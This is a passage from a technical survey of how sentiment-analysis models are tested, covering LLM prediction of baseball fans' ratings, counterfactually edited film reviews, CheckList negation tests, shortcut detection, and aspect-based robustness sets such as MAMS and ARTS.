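*Navigating by the stars* also reports that expensive products and premium brands had higher ratings than their test scores would predict. This seems to contradict Zeng's finding that people are harsher on expensive products, but both could be true. People may rate a well-known brand highly for reasons the tests don't measure, and someone who paid more for the same product may still rate it lower.

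Accuracy at predicting reviewers' verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a sentiment model knows about product quality. A model that predicted every product's average Amazon rating perfectly would still pick the product with the better test score only 57% of the time.

### Predicting baseball fans' ratings

Two studies from April 2026 test how much of a person's verdict a current kind of language model can recover from text. Andrew Hong, Jason Potteiger and Zapata, who wrote them, work for Dimension Labs, which sells text analysis. The studies used surveys from about 10,000 people who had attended games of five Major League Baseball teams between March and June 2025. Each fan rated the overall experience from 0 to 10. The next question repeated the number and read, "Please tell us why you selected that number."

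*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* gave GPT-4.1 only the written answers and asked it to estimate each fan's rating. Its prediction was exactly right for 36% of fans and within one point for 67%. The predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the real ratings but were about one point too low on average.

The model seems to have tracked the fans' overall judgement rather than any one part of the day. Fans also rated the staff, food, parking and other details separately, and none of those ratings correlated above 0.52 with the model's predictions. The size of the model's error was almost unrelated to any of them, so the model was not simply giving too much weight to complaints about parking, for example. The errors were not random either, since 87% of the predictions were identical and 99.9% were within one point when the researchers ran the same prompt again.

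Accuracy depended heavily on what the fan had actually given:

| Fan's rating | Number of fans | Within one point | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 234 | 34% | 1.86 too high |
| 3 | 268 | 85% | 0.07 too low |
| 5 | 603 | 40% | 1.43 too low |
| 7 | 1,144 | 46% | 1.82 too low |
| 9 | 1,547 | 69% | 1.19 too low |
| 10 | 3,187 | 90% | 0.48 too low |

The errors at 0 and 10 are partly unavoidable, since a wrong guess can only be too high at 0 and too low at 10. The average fan gave 7.7, so someone who found a comment hard to interpret and guessed cautiously would choose a number between 5 and 7.7. GPT-4.1's guesses for fans who gave a 5 averaged about 3.6, so caution alone can't explain the error there.

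### Salience against verdict

The researchers attribute the low predictions to a difference between what people decide and what they write about. One fan wrote only about a promotional jersey. The fan had come two hours early to get one, and staff refused because the fan had the wrong kind of ticket. GPT-4.1 predicted a 3, but the fan had given the day a 10. The researchers interpret the 10 as the fan's verdict on the whole day and describe the jersey as salient, meaning memorable or unusual enough to report.

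The psychologist Norbert Schwarz argued that answering an open question is a different task from using a rating scale. People who are asked for an explanation recall specific incidents, which are often unpleasant or surprising. A rating reflects their general impression, which for a sports fan also includes the comfortable seat, the pleasant weather and years of affection for the team. Few fans would think to mention those, although they may be the main reasons for a high score.

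The survey's wording may have added to the effect. Someone who gives a 9 and then has to explain the number may well explain why it wasn't a 10. One fan who gave a 9 began, "I selected this number for one distinct reason", and described a single bad incident. GPT-4.1 predicted that the fan had given a 2. Neither of the prompts used in the two studies included the fact that the fan was explaining a number already given. A reader who knew this might have guessed that the complaint was the only thing wrong with the day.

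Dimension Labs has a commercial interest in this interpretation. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* concludes that companies should not try to remove the difference between predicted and reported ratings, because it can identify satisfied customers who have had a bad experience. That may be useful to a business, but it also presents the product's errors as a benefit. The interpretation needs more evidence than a pattern in the errors.

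### A better prompt and a newer model

A follow-up paper, *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), tested whether a better prompt or a different model would reduce the errors. The new prompt told the model to use the fan's overall verdict if the comment stated one, and otherwise to weigh the positives against the negatives. It also included the instruction "Do not over-penalize a minor complaint" for comments that were otherwise strongly positive.

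| Prompt | Model | Exactly right | Within one point | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 0.96 too low |
| New | GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 0.83 too low |
| New | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.09 too low |
| New | GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 61% | 1.18 too low |

The new prompt helped GPT-4.1 a little. Switching from GPT-4.1 to the newer GPT-5.2 removed the gain, but the researchers did not run GPT-5.2 with the original prompt, so the new prompt's effect on that model is unclear.

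The wording of the comments made a much larger difference. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 was within one point for 86% of comments that contained positive keywords and no negative ones. The share fell to 68% for comments with both kinds, 58% for comments with neither and 44% for comments with only negative keywords. Longer comments were no easier, as the model was within one point for 71% of those under 500 characters and 63% of those between 500 and 999.

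Hong and colleagues conclude that two things limit accuracy. Models give too much weight to negative language, which a prompt can partly correct, and the text lacks some of the necessary information, which leaves a gap that they say "no engineering can close". They concede that their data cannot fully separate the effect of missing information from other explanations, such as a bias against negative words or fans' tendency to give generous scores.

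### Missing information or too much weight on complaints

Missing information and a negative bias should produce different errors. If a fan's comment doesn't show how much a long queue mattered, the model will predict too high a rating for some fans and too low a rating for others. But its predictions should be right on average, provided they are calibrated to how fans generally rate their visits. An average error of nearly one point therefore needs another explanation, such as the model giving too much weight to complaints or not accounting for how generously baseball fans rate.

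This part of the error is also easy to correct. When GPT-4.1 predicted a 6 with the original prompt, the fans' actual ratings averaged 7.4. A company with enough past surveys could replace each predicted number with the average rating fans gave when the model predicted that number, as *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* recommends. The correction requires no new information about the individual fan.

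Other evidence from the researchers fits both explanations. GPT-4.1 did worst on comments with only negative keywords, which could be because fans left out the good parts of the day or because the model overreacted to the keywords. The direction of the large errors doesn't settle the question either. With the new prompt, 86% of the predictions that were off by two points or more were too low, but about half of the fans gave a 9 or a 10, and a prediction can't be two points too high for those ratings.

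The new prompt could have been a better test because it included an instruction to discount minor complaints. If the main problem was overreaction to negative words, accuracy should have risen most on comments that mixed praise with complaint. It stayed at 68% on those comments and rose by two or three points on the other kinds. This is slight evidence against a simple bias towards negative words, but with only 767 mixed comments, chance variation could have hidden a gain of two or three points. The model may also not have followed the instruction very well.

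A more direct way to look for the bias is to have a model and people judge the same text, without asking either to guess a hidden rating. In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) used about 150,000 sentences and fragments from film reviews. At least three paid workers had scored the sentiment of each one, and the researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to classify it as positive, negative or neutral using only its text.

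The model and the workers gave opposite answers for 2,735 texts. In 91.6% of these, the model answered negative and the workers answered positive. The model also leaned negative on texts the workers had found neutral, classifying 25.1% of them as negative and 6.9% as positive.

The researchers then read 457 of the opposite cases to find out why. They divided the causes into context, where the sentiment depends on something outside the text, and language, where it depends on how the sentence works. Many of the model's negative labels were for praise that used unpleasant words, such as "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie" and a reviewer's statement that a film ended "with scenes so terrifying I'm still stunned". The workers took both as compliments. Descriptions of how a reviewer coped with a disturbing film led to 25 of the disagreements, and in 20 of those the model's label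 was negative and the workers' was positive.

Mistakes in the other direction had different causes. When a reviewer criticised a film by recommending another as "much funnier", GPT-4o labelled the text positive. Of the 38 disagreements that involved a reference to another work or activity, GPT-4o was more positive than the workers in 34. The old-kettle review from the first section is difficult for a similar reason, except that it criticises the other product.

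The paid workers were not always right. The researchers judged all 457 texts themselves and sided with the model in 44% of cases. But when the model had answered negative and the workers positive, the researchers sided with the model only 18% of the time. They had chosen the texts of this type that the workers found most strongly positive, so the model was likely to look bad on them. The imbalance among all 2,735 opposite answers is still large, and it does not depend on that selection.

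Messerschmidt and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a language model can read text more negatively than people do, even when the text is complete. The evidence is less direct for baseball surveys, because GPT-4o is an older model and many of the film texts were fragments that are hard for anyone to judge. But GPT-5.2's predictions were also too low, by 1.09 points on average, despite an instruction to be lenient about minor complaints. The results for French product reviews in the first section also fit this pattern, since three commercial models from 2026 misjudged far more positive reviews than negative ones.

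### How much is really missing

Correcting the average error would still leave many predictions wrong. A correlation doesn't change when every prediction is raised by a fixed amount or stretched over a wider range, so after such a correction it would still be 0.82. Its square is about 0.67, which means that a third of the variation in fans' ratings would remain unexplained. Fans' ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so the typical size of the remaining error would be

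2.4 × √(1 − 0.67) ≈ 1.4 points.

Some of that must be information the comments lack. One fan complained sarcastically about the queues and the strain in their neck but gave the day a 10, which a reader could hardly have guessed. Another wrote "The game was exciting and we won!!" and then described a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor. That fan gave the day an 8, while the model predicted a 4. A reader can tell that the day had a good part and a bad part, but not exactly how much the vendor spoiled it.

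In other cases the comment did contain the relevant information. One fan wrote, "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2", and had given a 10. GPT-4.1 predicted a 2. The comment is confusing because the survey had asked about that particular game, but it does include the fan's rating. Another fan praised the team's handling of a rain delay and then complained about a promise of free tickets. The fan gave a 1 and the model predicted a 9. Too much weight on negative words can't explain this error, since the model gave too little weight to the complaint.

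The best way to tell how many errors are of each kind would be to have people guess the ratings from the same comments. If their guesses were also one point too low, the comments would be misleading, but if they were right on average, the model would be at fault. Hong and colleagues did not make this comparison. The readers in *The Rating Game* are only a rough substitute, because they read longer reviews, of films, and their guesses were averaged across several people. Those averages correlated at about 0.85 with the reviewers' own ratings, close to GPT-4.1's 0.82 with the fans' ratings, so both were plausibly near the limit of how well ratings can be predicted from such texts.

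On this evidence, missing information probably explains much of the scatter in the predictions but not their low average. The claim that no engineering could do better is too strong, because the researchers tried only two prompts and three models, and never told a model which question the fan was answering or showed it examples of how other fans had rated their visits.

This difference determines which disagreement cases can test a model's judgement. If a fan gives a 10 but writes only a complaint, 3 is a reasonable prediction from the text, and the error isn't evidence that the model confuses tone with verdict. The old-kettle review is a fairer test because a careful reader can work out the verdict from the text.

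## Tests that edit reviews to reverse the verdict

Disagreement cases are rare in ordinary data, so researchers often write their own tests. They usually use counterfactual edits, which are small rewrites that change one thing in a review and leave the rest alone. To test a sentiment model, an editor changes the reviewer's verdict.

### How the test works

An editor takes a review with a known verdict and changes as few words as possible to reverse it. A second person checks that the new verdict is clear. Then a researcher gives the model both versions and records whether each prediction is right. Both versions describe the same product in nearly the same words, so a model that relies on the unchanged text will give the same answer twice and get one wrong.

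Some edits reverse both the tone and the verdict of a review, while others reverse only the verdict. Here is an invented example of each, from a vacuum cleaner review.

| Edit | Positive original | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Suction | "The suction is excellent and emptying the bin is easy." | "The suction is feeble and emptying the bin is a struggle." |
| Complaints | "Friends warned me that it was weak, noisy and badly made. None of that is true." | "Friends warned me that it was weak, noisy and badly made. All of that is true." |

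A model that only followed tone would pass the suction test, because "feeble" and "a struggle" have a negative tone, but it would fail the complaints test, because both versions consist mostly of criticism. Only an edit like the one in the complaints test can show that a model has learned more than sentence sentiment. The suction test is still useful because it exposes a model that relies on something unrelated to the buyer's opinion, such as the type of product.

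### Film and book reviews rewritten by hand

For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative. Each rewrite had to fit the opposite label, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Two workers rewrote each review. The researchers read every rewrite, rejected about 2%, and ended up with 2,440 pairs. They set aside 488 of these for testing.

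They trained several classifiers on only the original reviews and tested them on both the original and edited versions. One was a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions. This one was not pretrained. Another classifier used ELMo, a pretrained model slightly older than BERT.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewritten versions |
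|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, using word counts | 1,707 | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| BiLSTM | 1,707 | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| ELMo with an LSTM | 1,707 | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| BERT | 1,707 | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BiLSTM | 19,000 | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| BERT | 19,000 | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The classifier based on word counts did no better than guessing on the rewritten reviews, and the BiLSTM did only slightly better. BERT's accuracy fell by about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT relied less on patterns peculiar to these reviews because it was pretrained on so much other text. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ELMo classifier also used pretraining and lost 15 points.

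The weaker classifiers failed because they had learned cues that the editors didn't change. The word-count classifier treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. An editor who reverses the verdict on a horror film has no reason to change the genre, so if most horror reviews were negative before the rewriting, most are positive afterwards, and "horror" now predicts the wrong verdict. This makes the test harder than one on reviews that lack the cue, so the BiLSTM may have learned more about opinions than its score of 55.7% suggests.

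The researchers also deleted the passages that the editors had changed and trained classifiers on the remaining text. That text was compatible with either verdict, but a BiLSTM trained on it still got 60.2% of ordinary test reviews right. BERT got 49.2%, which is no better than chance.

Wang and Culotta, who had earlier removed "Spielberg" from a word-based classifier, found similar results for book reviews. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), they edited 500 sentences from Amazon Kindle reviews to reverse their sentiment. A word-based classifier fell from 88.8% on the original sentences to 51.4% on the edited ones, and an LSTM fell from 90.8% to 64.2%. One cause was the word "free", which isn't negative itself but is common in complaints about free books.

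Wang and Culotta then made artificial reviews for the training data by replacing opinion words with their opposites and reversing the label, so that a negative review containing "boring" became a positive one containing "interesting". When people chose the list of opinion words, this raised the LSTM's accuracy on edited sentences to 84.0% but lowered its accuracy on the originals to 86.4%. The lost accuracy had probably come from words like "free". Wang and Culotta did not test BERT or any similar classifier, so their Kindle results apply only to methods that few developers would choose today.

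### What the editors changed

BERT's high score on the rewritten film reviews shows that it relied much less on genre and similar cues. It doesn't show that BERT had learned to recognize verdicts, because most of the edits resembled the suction example, and a model that followed tone perfectly would get most of the reviews right. When workers made a negative review positive, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and the words they added included "great", "best" and "amazing".

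Some workers made less direct edits. They suggested sarcasm by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic", or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic" in a description of the setting. These edits would better test whether a model can distinguish tone from verdict, but Kaushik and colleagues report a single score for all kinds of edit. Other workers changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", which lets a model identify the verdict from the rating alone.

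Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit the same film reviews for *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a test example together with slightly altered versions of it, usually with different correct answers. Three researchers spent about 70 hours writing and checking edits for 588 reviews, without looking at how any model responded. BERT scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions. This drop of nearly ten points was twice as large as the drop on the crowd workers' edits for the BERT model with a similar starting score.

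Unclear writing doesn't explain the difference. Researchers who had not written the edits labelled at least 100 of the pairs, scoring 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

BERT got both versions right in 77.8% of the pairs. The two versions have opposite labels, so BERT gave the same answer to both whenever it got exactly one of them right. The share of such pairs is

93.8 + 84.2 − 2 × 77.8 = 22.4%.

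In more than a fifth of the pairs, reversing the verdict did not change BERT's prediction. In most of these pairs, BERT misclassified the edited review.

Leftover tone may be part of the reason. In one example, the editor changed a viewer's reaction from "quite sick by the end" to "quite happy", but left in a remark that the newspaper had given the film a bad review. A model that added up the tone of every sentence could still count that remark against the film. Other leftover cues, such as genre, could have had the same effect, and there is no way to separate these explanations using the scores alone. Even so, BERT handled film reviews relatively well. Of the other nine datasets for which Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets, mostly for other language tasks, only one showed a smaller fall.

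### Negation, change over time and other people's opinions

Researchers can isolate one difficulty at a time by writing short test sentences instead of editing whole reviews. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that generates such sentences from templates. It can produce hundreds of sentences from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" by filling the gaps from lists of words. Most of the paper's sentiment tests were about airlines.

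They tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system got wrong. For the first two rows, both "positive" and "neutral" counted as correct.

| Difficulty | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
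| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negation far from the praise | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Change over time | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Whose opinion it is | "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |

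BERT and RoBERTa got almost every sentence right when it contained a plain opinion word, as in "I despised that aircraft", so the move from films to airlines does not explain their errors.

A model that fails on "The food is not poor" can't reliably gauge even tone, because reading a sentence's sentiment includes handling negation. The last two rows come closer to testing whether a model can tell tone from verdict. Those sentences contain one favourable opinion and one unfavourable one, and the model has to choose the one the writer holds now. The old-kettle review presents a similar problem. RoBERTa, the best of the five, still failed on 30% of the sentences that reported someone else's opinion.

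BERT and RoBERTa scored within about two points of each other on held-out film sentences (92.7% and 94.8%), but their failure rates differed by 78 points on sentences with the negation at the end. Testing only the held-out sentences that contained a negation would not have exposed the problem, because BERT got 91.5% of those right. Presumably most of them were easier than the test sentences or contained other clues.

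Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. The figures describe how such systems performed then and are not a guide to the services the three companies sell now.

### Removing a cue without changing the verdict

An editor can also remove a suspected shortcut and leave the verdict as it was. The prediction should then stay the same, and if it moves, the model was probably relying on the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this kind of test in a procedure that they published in August 2026. It works as follows:

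1. GPT-4o reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. One such rule returns true if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful".
2. A program runs every rule on 5,000 training texts and keeps those associated with a label. The association must also hold in a separate part of the data. From the rules that pass, the program selects the ten that score best on a combination of strength, frequency and precision.
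3. The program looks for texts that contain a cue but have the opposite label, and checks whether the classifier tends to get them wrong. If it does, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue while keeping their label. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits.
4. The program compares the classifier's predictions before and after each edit:

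Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

Ravuru and Srivastava say the classifier relies on a cue if removing the cue lowers this probability by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

The procedure can find shortcuts where they exist. It confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten selected cues, and RoBERTa on six, when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, removing words that the two sentences shared lowered BERT's probability for "follows" by up to 15 points.

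BERT relied on none of the cues that Ravuru and Srivastava tested on film reviews. They used SST-2, the collection of film-review sentences also used in the CheckList experiments, and full reviews from IMDb. All ten cues selected for each dataset were patterns of opinion words. For example, 23% of negative IMDb reviews contained "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible", and 84% of the reviews with one of those words were negative. Only five of the SST-2 cues and eight of the IMDb cues occurred in enough texts to test. The average change in probability was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDb.

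Ravuru and Srivastava expected this outcome. They argue that opinion words predict the label because the task measures opinion, whereas the number of words two sentences share has no logical connection with whether one follows from the other. Eisenstein similarly holds that a word can predict a label without being a shortcut.

Opinion words are legitimate evidence, as the argument shows, but that doesn't explain why removing them made almost no difference. A likelier reason is that the edits had to preserve the label. If GPT-4o replaced "superb" with "first-rate", it removed the cue but kept the praise. A model that classified every review purely by tone would also have shown almost no change, so the result isn't evidence against a general reliance on tone.

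Another experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava supports this interpretation. They used LEACE, which erases chosen information from a model's internal activations, to remove the information associated with the same eight IMDb cues. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They explain that this removed the model's general representation of sentiment and not just particular words. BERT apparently needed that representation, which the word-level edits had left intact.

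The finding is also limited to one training run of one model from 2018, on film reviews only. The rules can describe surface patterns such as word lists and text length, but not a topic, a style or an overall tone. None of the selected cues was a genre or a name, so the result doesn't conflict with the genre effects that Kaushik and colleagues found. In a human check of 100 edits, 94 had kept the right label, but those edits came from sentence pairs and online comments, not reviews.

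The threshold of three points could also hide small effects. If BERT gave a review a 99% probability of being negative, an edit that halved the odds would lower that probability only to 98%. The result does show that BERT's predictions on these reviews didn't depend heavily on any of the word lists tested.

### Objections to edited reviews

One objection is that editors make only a few kinds of change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied how this affects models trained with edited examples. Suppose an editor always reverses the label by changing a verb, for example from "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on these pairs learns to rely on verbs and may fail to detect a change from two children to three.

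They also prove a version of this for a simple linear model. Some features in it genuinely go with the label, others are spurious, and the editor changes only some of the genuine ones. The unchanged genuine features then appear with both labels, so the model learns to ignore them as if they were spurious. When the genuine and spurious features start out equally informative and equally variable, adding the edited data makes the model worse if the edited features carry less than

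(1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 77%

of the genuine signal. In an experiment with real sentence pairs, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on edits that only inserted words. It got 67.8% right on edits that replaced words, compared with 75.2% after training on the same number of ordinary examples.

These results come from training experiments on sentence pairs and questions about a passage, not reviews, but the same weakness affects tests. If every editor reversed the verdict by swapping adjectives, a model could pass even if it couldn't handle a comparison with an old kettle. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can show that a model is wrong near a particular review, but not that it has understood the task.

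This limits what a good score means without weakening the evidence from a bad one. Testers can also widen the range of edits by listing difficulties in advance, as recommended in CheckList. In a five-hour CheckList session, the Microsoft team responsible for the company's sentiment service came up with about 30 tests and found many faults that its own extensive testing had missed.

Another objection is that editing leaves detectable traces. BERT distinguished rewritten film reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The rewritten reviews also seem to be more uniform. After training on 1,707 rewritten reviews, BERT classified the sentiment of other rewritten reviews with 90.8% accuracy, compared with 87.4% when it was trained and tested on originals, using the same number for training. Joshi and He found that editing can also strengthen an existing shortcut.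 In their sentence pairs, words such as "not" already tended to go with contradictions, and the edits strengthened that tendency.

A model trained on edited reviews may therefore do well on an edited test partly because it has learned the editors' habits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports a result that fits this explanation. Models trained on machine-written edits of film reviews did better than models trained on the crowd workers' edits in most tests on text from other sources, but worse on tests that people had edited.

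Habits can't fully explain the results, however. After training on a mixture of original and rewritten film reviews, BERT scored 85.1% on unedited Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of originals alone. BERT must therefore have learned something from the rewritten reviews that carried over to other products.

The objection is even weaker for models trained only on original reviews, like those in the table of film results above. They couldn't have learned the editors' habits, so those habits can't have helped them pass. Unusual wording in the edited reviews might have made them fail, and the high human scores don't rule this out, because people may handle odd phrasing better than models do.

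*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) studied sentence pairs and found no advantage in training on edited examples over the same amount of ordinary data. It still recommends using edits to find gaps in tests.

### Language models since 2025

Scores for current language models on these edited sets are hard to find. The edited reviews may also be in the models' training data, since Kaushik et al. and Gardner et al. put them online years ago.

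Recent researchers have more often used language models to write the edits. In *iFlip* (2026), three openly available models, the largest being Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, rewrite IMDb reviews and improve their attempts in response to feedback. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), a model edits a film review to reverse its sentiment and then classifies its own edit. It compares the two versions to reconsider which three words in the original mattered most.

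*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) treats the edit as an explanation of the model's earlier answer. The model classifies a paragraph about a film, then makes the smallest change that should reverse its classification. In the example given with the instructions, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This edit replaces every word of opinion, so it reverses the tone as well as the verdict.

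Editing reviews to reverse the verdict would be a poor test of judgement if the same model made the edits and labelled the results. A model that equated verdict with tone would reverse the tone and then label the verdict as reversed. Its labels would match its edits even when the verdict had not changed. A useful test needs labels from people who can tell when tone and verdict differ.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026) examines whether models repeat their original answer when a question is changed to its opposite. It covers question answering, where a model must retrieve or work out a fact, so its results would not transfer directly to reviews.

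The best available evidence on current models therefore comes from their mistakes on ordinary reviews. On French product reviews, three commercial models misread satisfied buyers who mentioned a fault. Leftover negative tone in an edited review would cause the same kind of error. But without an edited version of each review for comparison, the mistakes could have other explanations.

New pairs like the complaints example would be a more direct test. An editor would reverse the verdict by changing a word or two, leave nearly all the praise or criticism in place, and have several people confirm both labels. A model that followed tone would give both versions the same label, so it would score 50% on the individual reviews but get no pair entirely right.

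## Tests of whether the model knows which part of the product is being judged

A buyer who writes "The battery is superb but the screen is dim" has given two opinions, so neither "positive" nor "negative" describes the whole sentence. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the model receives a sentence and the name of one aspect, and classifies the writer's opinion of that aspect as positive, negative or neutral. Here the right answer is positive for the battery and negative for the screen. An aspect is usually neutral when the writer mentions it without judging it.

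To fine-tune a model like BERT for this task, developers add a special marker and the aspect's name after each sentence, then train the model on human labels for each aspect. Some datasets take aspects from the words of the sentence, such as "lobster", while others use fixed categories such as food and service.

A reviewer's overall verdict depends on their opinions of particular aspects of the product. A diner who loved the food and disliked the wallpaper will probably give a good rating, while one who loved only the wallpaper probably won't. To predict this difference, a model must know which aspect each opinion is about and how much each aspect matters.

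### Why ordinary test sets let a model ignore the aspect

Most researchers have used the same two test sets, one of laptop reviews and one of restaurant reviews, from a 2014 competition called SemEval. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, surveyed 63 papers on the task from leading conferences and found that 50 used these sets.

Few of the sentences in these aspect-labelled datasets contain mixed opinions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Challenge Dataset and Effective Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, found that 26.6% of the labelled restaurant aspects and 20.1% of the laptop aspects came from a sentence with at least two aspects of different sentiment. The share was 9.6% when the restaurant aspects were broad categories, and 0.1% in a dataset of Twitter posts. The remaining sentences have one aspect, or several with the same sentiment, so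 the sentiment of the whole sentence is the right answer for each aspect.

Jiang and colleagues therefore built MAMS (Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment), a collection of sentences from restaurant reviews in which at least two aspects always differ in sentiment. It has 13,854 labelled aspects, or 2.62 per sentence on average. A classifier that gives one answer per sentence must get at least one aspect wrong every time, so its accuracy can't exceed

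1 − 1/2.62 ≈ 62%.

One of the tested models, a small network called TextCNN, takes the sentence as input but not the aspect. It scored 75.9% on the 2014 restaurant reviews and 52.7% on MAMS. BERT, which takes both as input, scored 84.5% and 82.2%.

TextCNN is also weaker than BERT in other ways. Xing and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning BERT with and without the aspect.

| Test set | BERT with the aspect | BERT without the aspect | Difference |
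|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, 2014 | 77.6% | 73.0% | 4.6 points |
| Restaurants, 2014 | 83.0% | 80.6% | 2.4 points |
| Restaurants, MAMS | 84.5% | 49.3% | 35.3 points |

On the 2014 restaurant reviews, a classifier given the aspect being judged was only 2.4 points more accurate than one without it. As with rules V and T, the two can differ only on mixed sentences, and the test set has few of them.

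### ARTS: reversing one opinion at a time

Xing and colleagues also made a harder test, the Aspect Robustness Test Set (ARTS), from the 2014 sets. A program altered each test sentence in up to three ways. In their example, the question is always about the burgers.

| Change | Sentence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries." | Positive |
| Reverse the opinion of this aspect | "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries." | Negative |
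| Reverse the opinions of other aspects | "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries." | Positive |
| Add aspects with the opposite sentiment | "Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever!" | Positive |

To reverse an opinion, the program replaced the opinion word with an opposite or, if it found none that fitted, inserted "not". It also changed "and" to "but" where the new sentence needed it. If another aspect already had the opposite sentiment, the program exaggerated that sentiment with a word such as "extremely". For the last kind of change, it added one to three phrases from elsewhere in the dataset, such as "service is severely slow", to the end of the sentence. Two native speakers then checked the sentences, accepted more than 92% as fluent and more than 93% as having the intended sentiments, and corrected the rest.

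A model gets credit for an original sentence only if it answers correctly for that sentence and for every altered version of it. The table gives the results for restaurant reviews. The second-to-last column shows the ARTS score after training on MAMS. The last column shows the score after training on the ordinary training sentences plus altered ones from the same program, which Xing and colleagues call adversarial training.

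| Model | Ordinary accuracy | ARTS score | ARTS, trained on MAMS | ARTS, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 75.2% | 21.5% | 24.0% | 38.0% |
| GatedCNN | 77.0% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 37.5% |
| AttLSTM | 76.0% | 14.6% | 22.3% | 48.7% |
| TD-LSTM | 78.1% | 30.2% | 41.6% | 62.8% |
| GCN | 77.9% | 24.7% | 46.5% | 61.5% |
| BERT without the aspect | 80.6% | 10.9% | 13.0% | 45.8% |
| CapsBERT | 83.5% | 55.4% | 61.4% | 75.8% |
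| BERT | 83.0% | 54.8% | 62.8% | 74.8% |
| BERT, with extra pretraining on reviews | 86.7% | 59.3% | 62.8% | 74.6% |

The paper's best-known figure, a drop of up to 69.73 points, comes from a version of BERT that was not given the aspect. Xing and colleagues included it to show how a model performs when it ignores the aspect completely. Among models that were given the aspect, GatedCNN, one of the five older networks in the table, had the largest drop, at 63.8 points. BERT with the aspect dropped 28.2 points.

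Part of every drop comes from the scoring rule, which passes a sentence only if the model gets every version of it right. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each version right, it would pass only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the sentences that have all four versions.

Plain accuracy on each kind of change is easier to interpret. When the program added aspects with the opposite sentiment, BERT's accuracy on restaurants fell by only 3.8 points, compared with almost 50 when BERT wasn't given the aspect. BERT had clearly learned to connect opinions with aspects to some extent. When it was given the aspect, its largest loss, from 90.1% to 63.0%, came when the program reversed the opinion of that aspect. The scores don't show why accuracy fell so far. Praise for the other aspects may have outweighed the new complaint, or BERT may have misread the negation where the program had inserted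 "not", a weakness that Ribeiro and colleagues had found in sentences about airlines.

### What adversarial training taught the models

Adversarial training raised the ARTS score of every model, by 13.6 to 36.8 points across the laptop and restaurant reviews. BERT without the aspect also improved, from 10.9% to 45.8% on restaurants, but it can't have learned to use the aspect because it never received one. It had probably learned patterns in the program's edits. For example, a phrase added to the end of a sentence usually has the opposite sentiment from the right answer, and so does an opinion strengthened with "extremely". The other models could have used the same patterns, so their gains overstate how much they learned about aspects.

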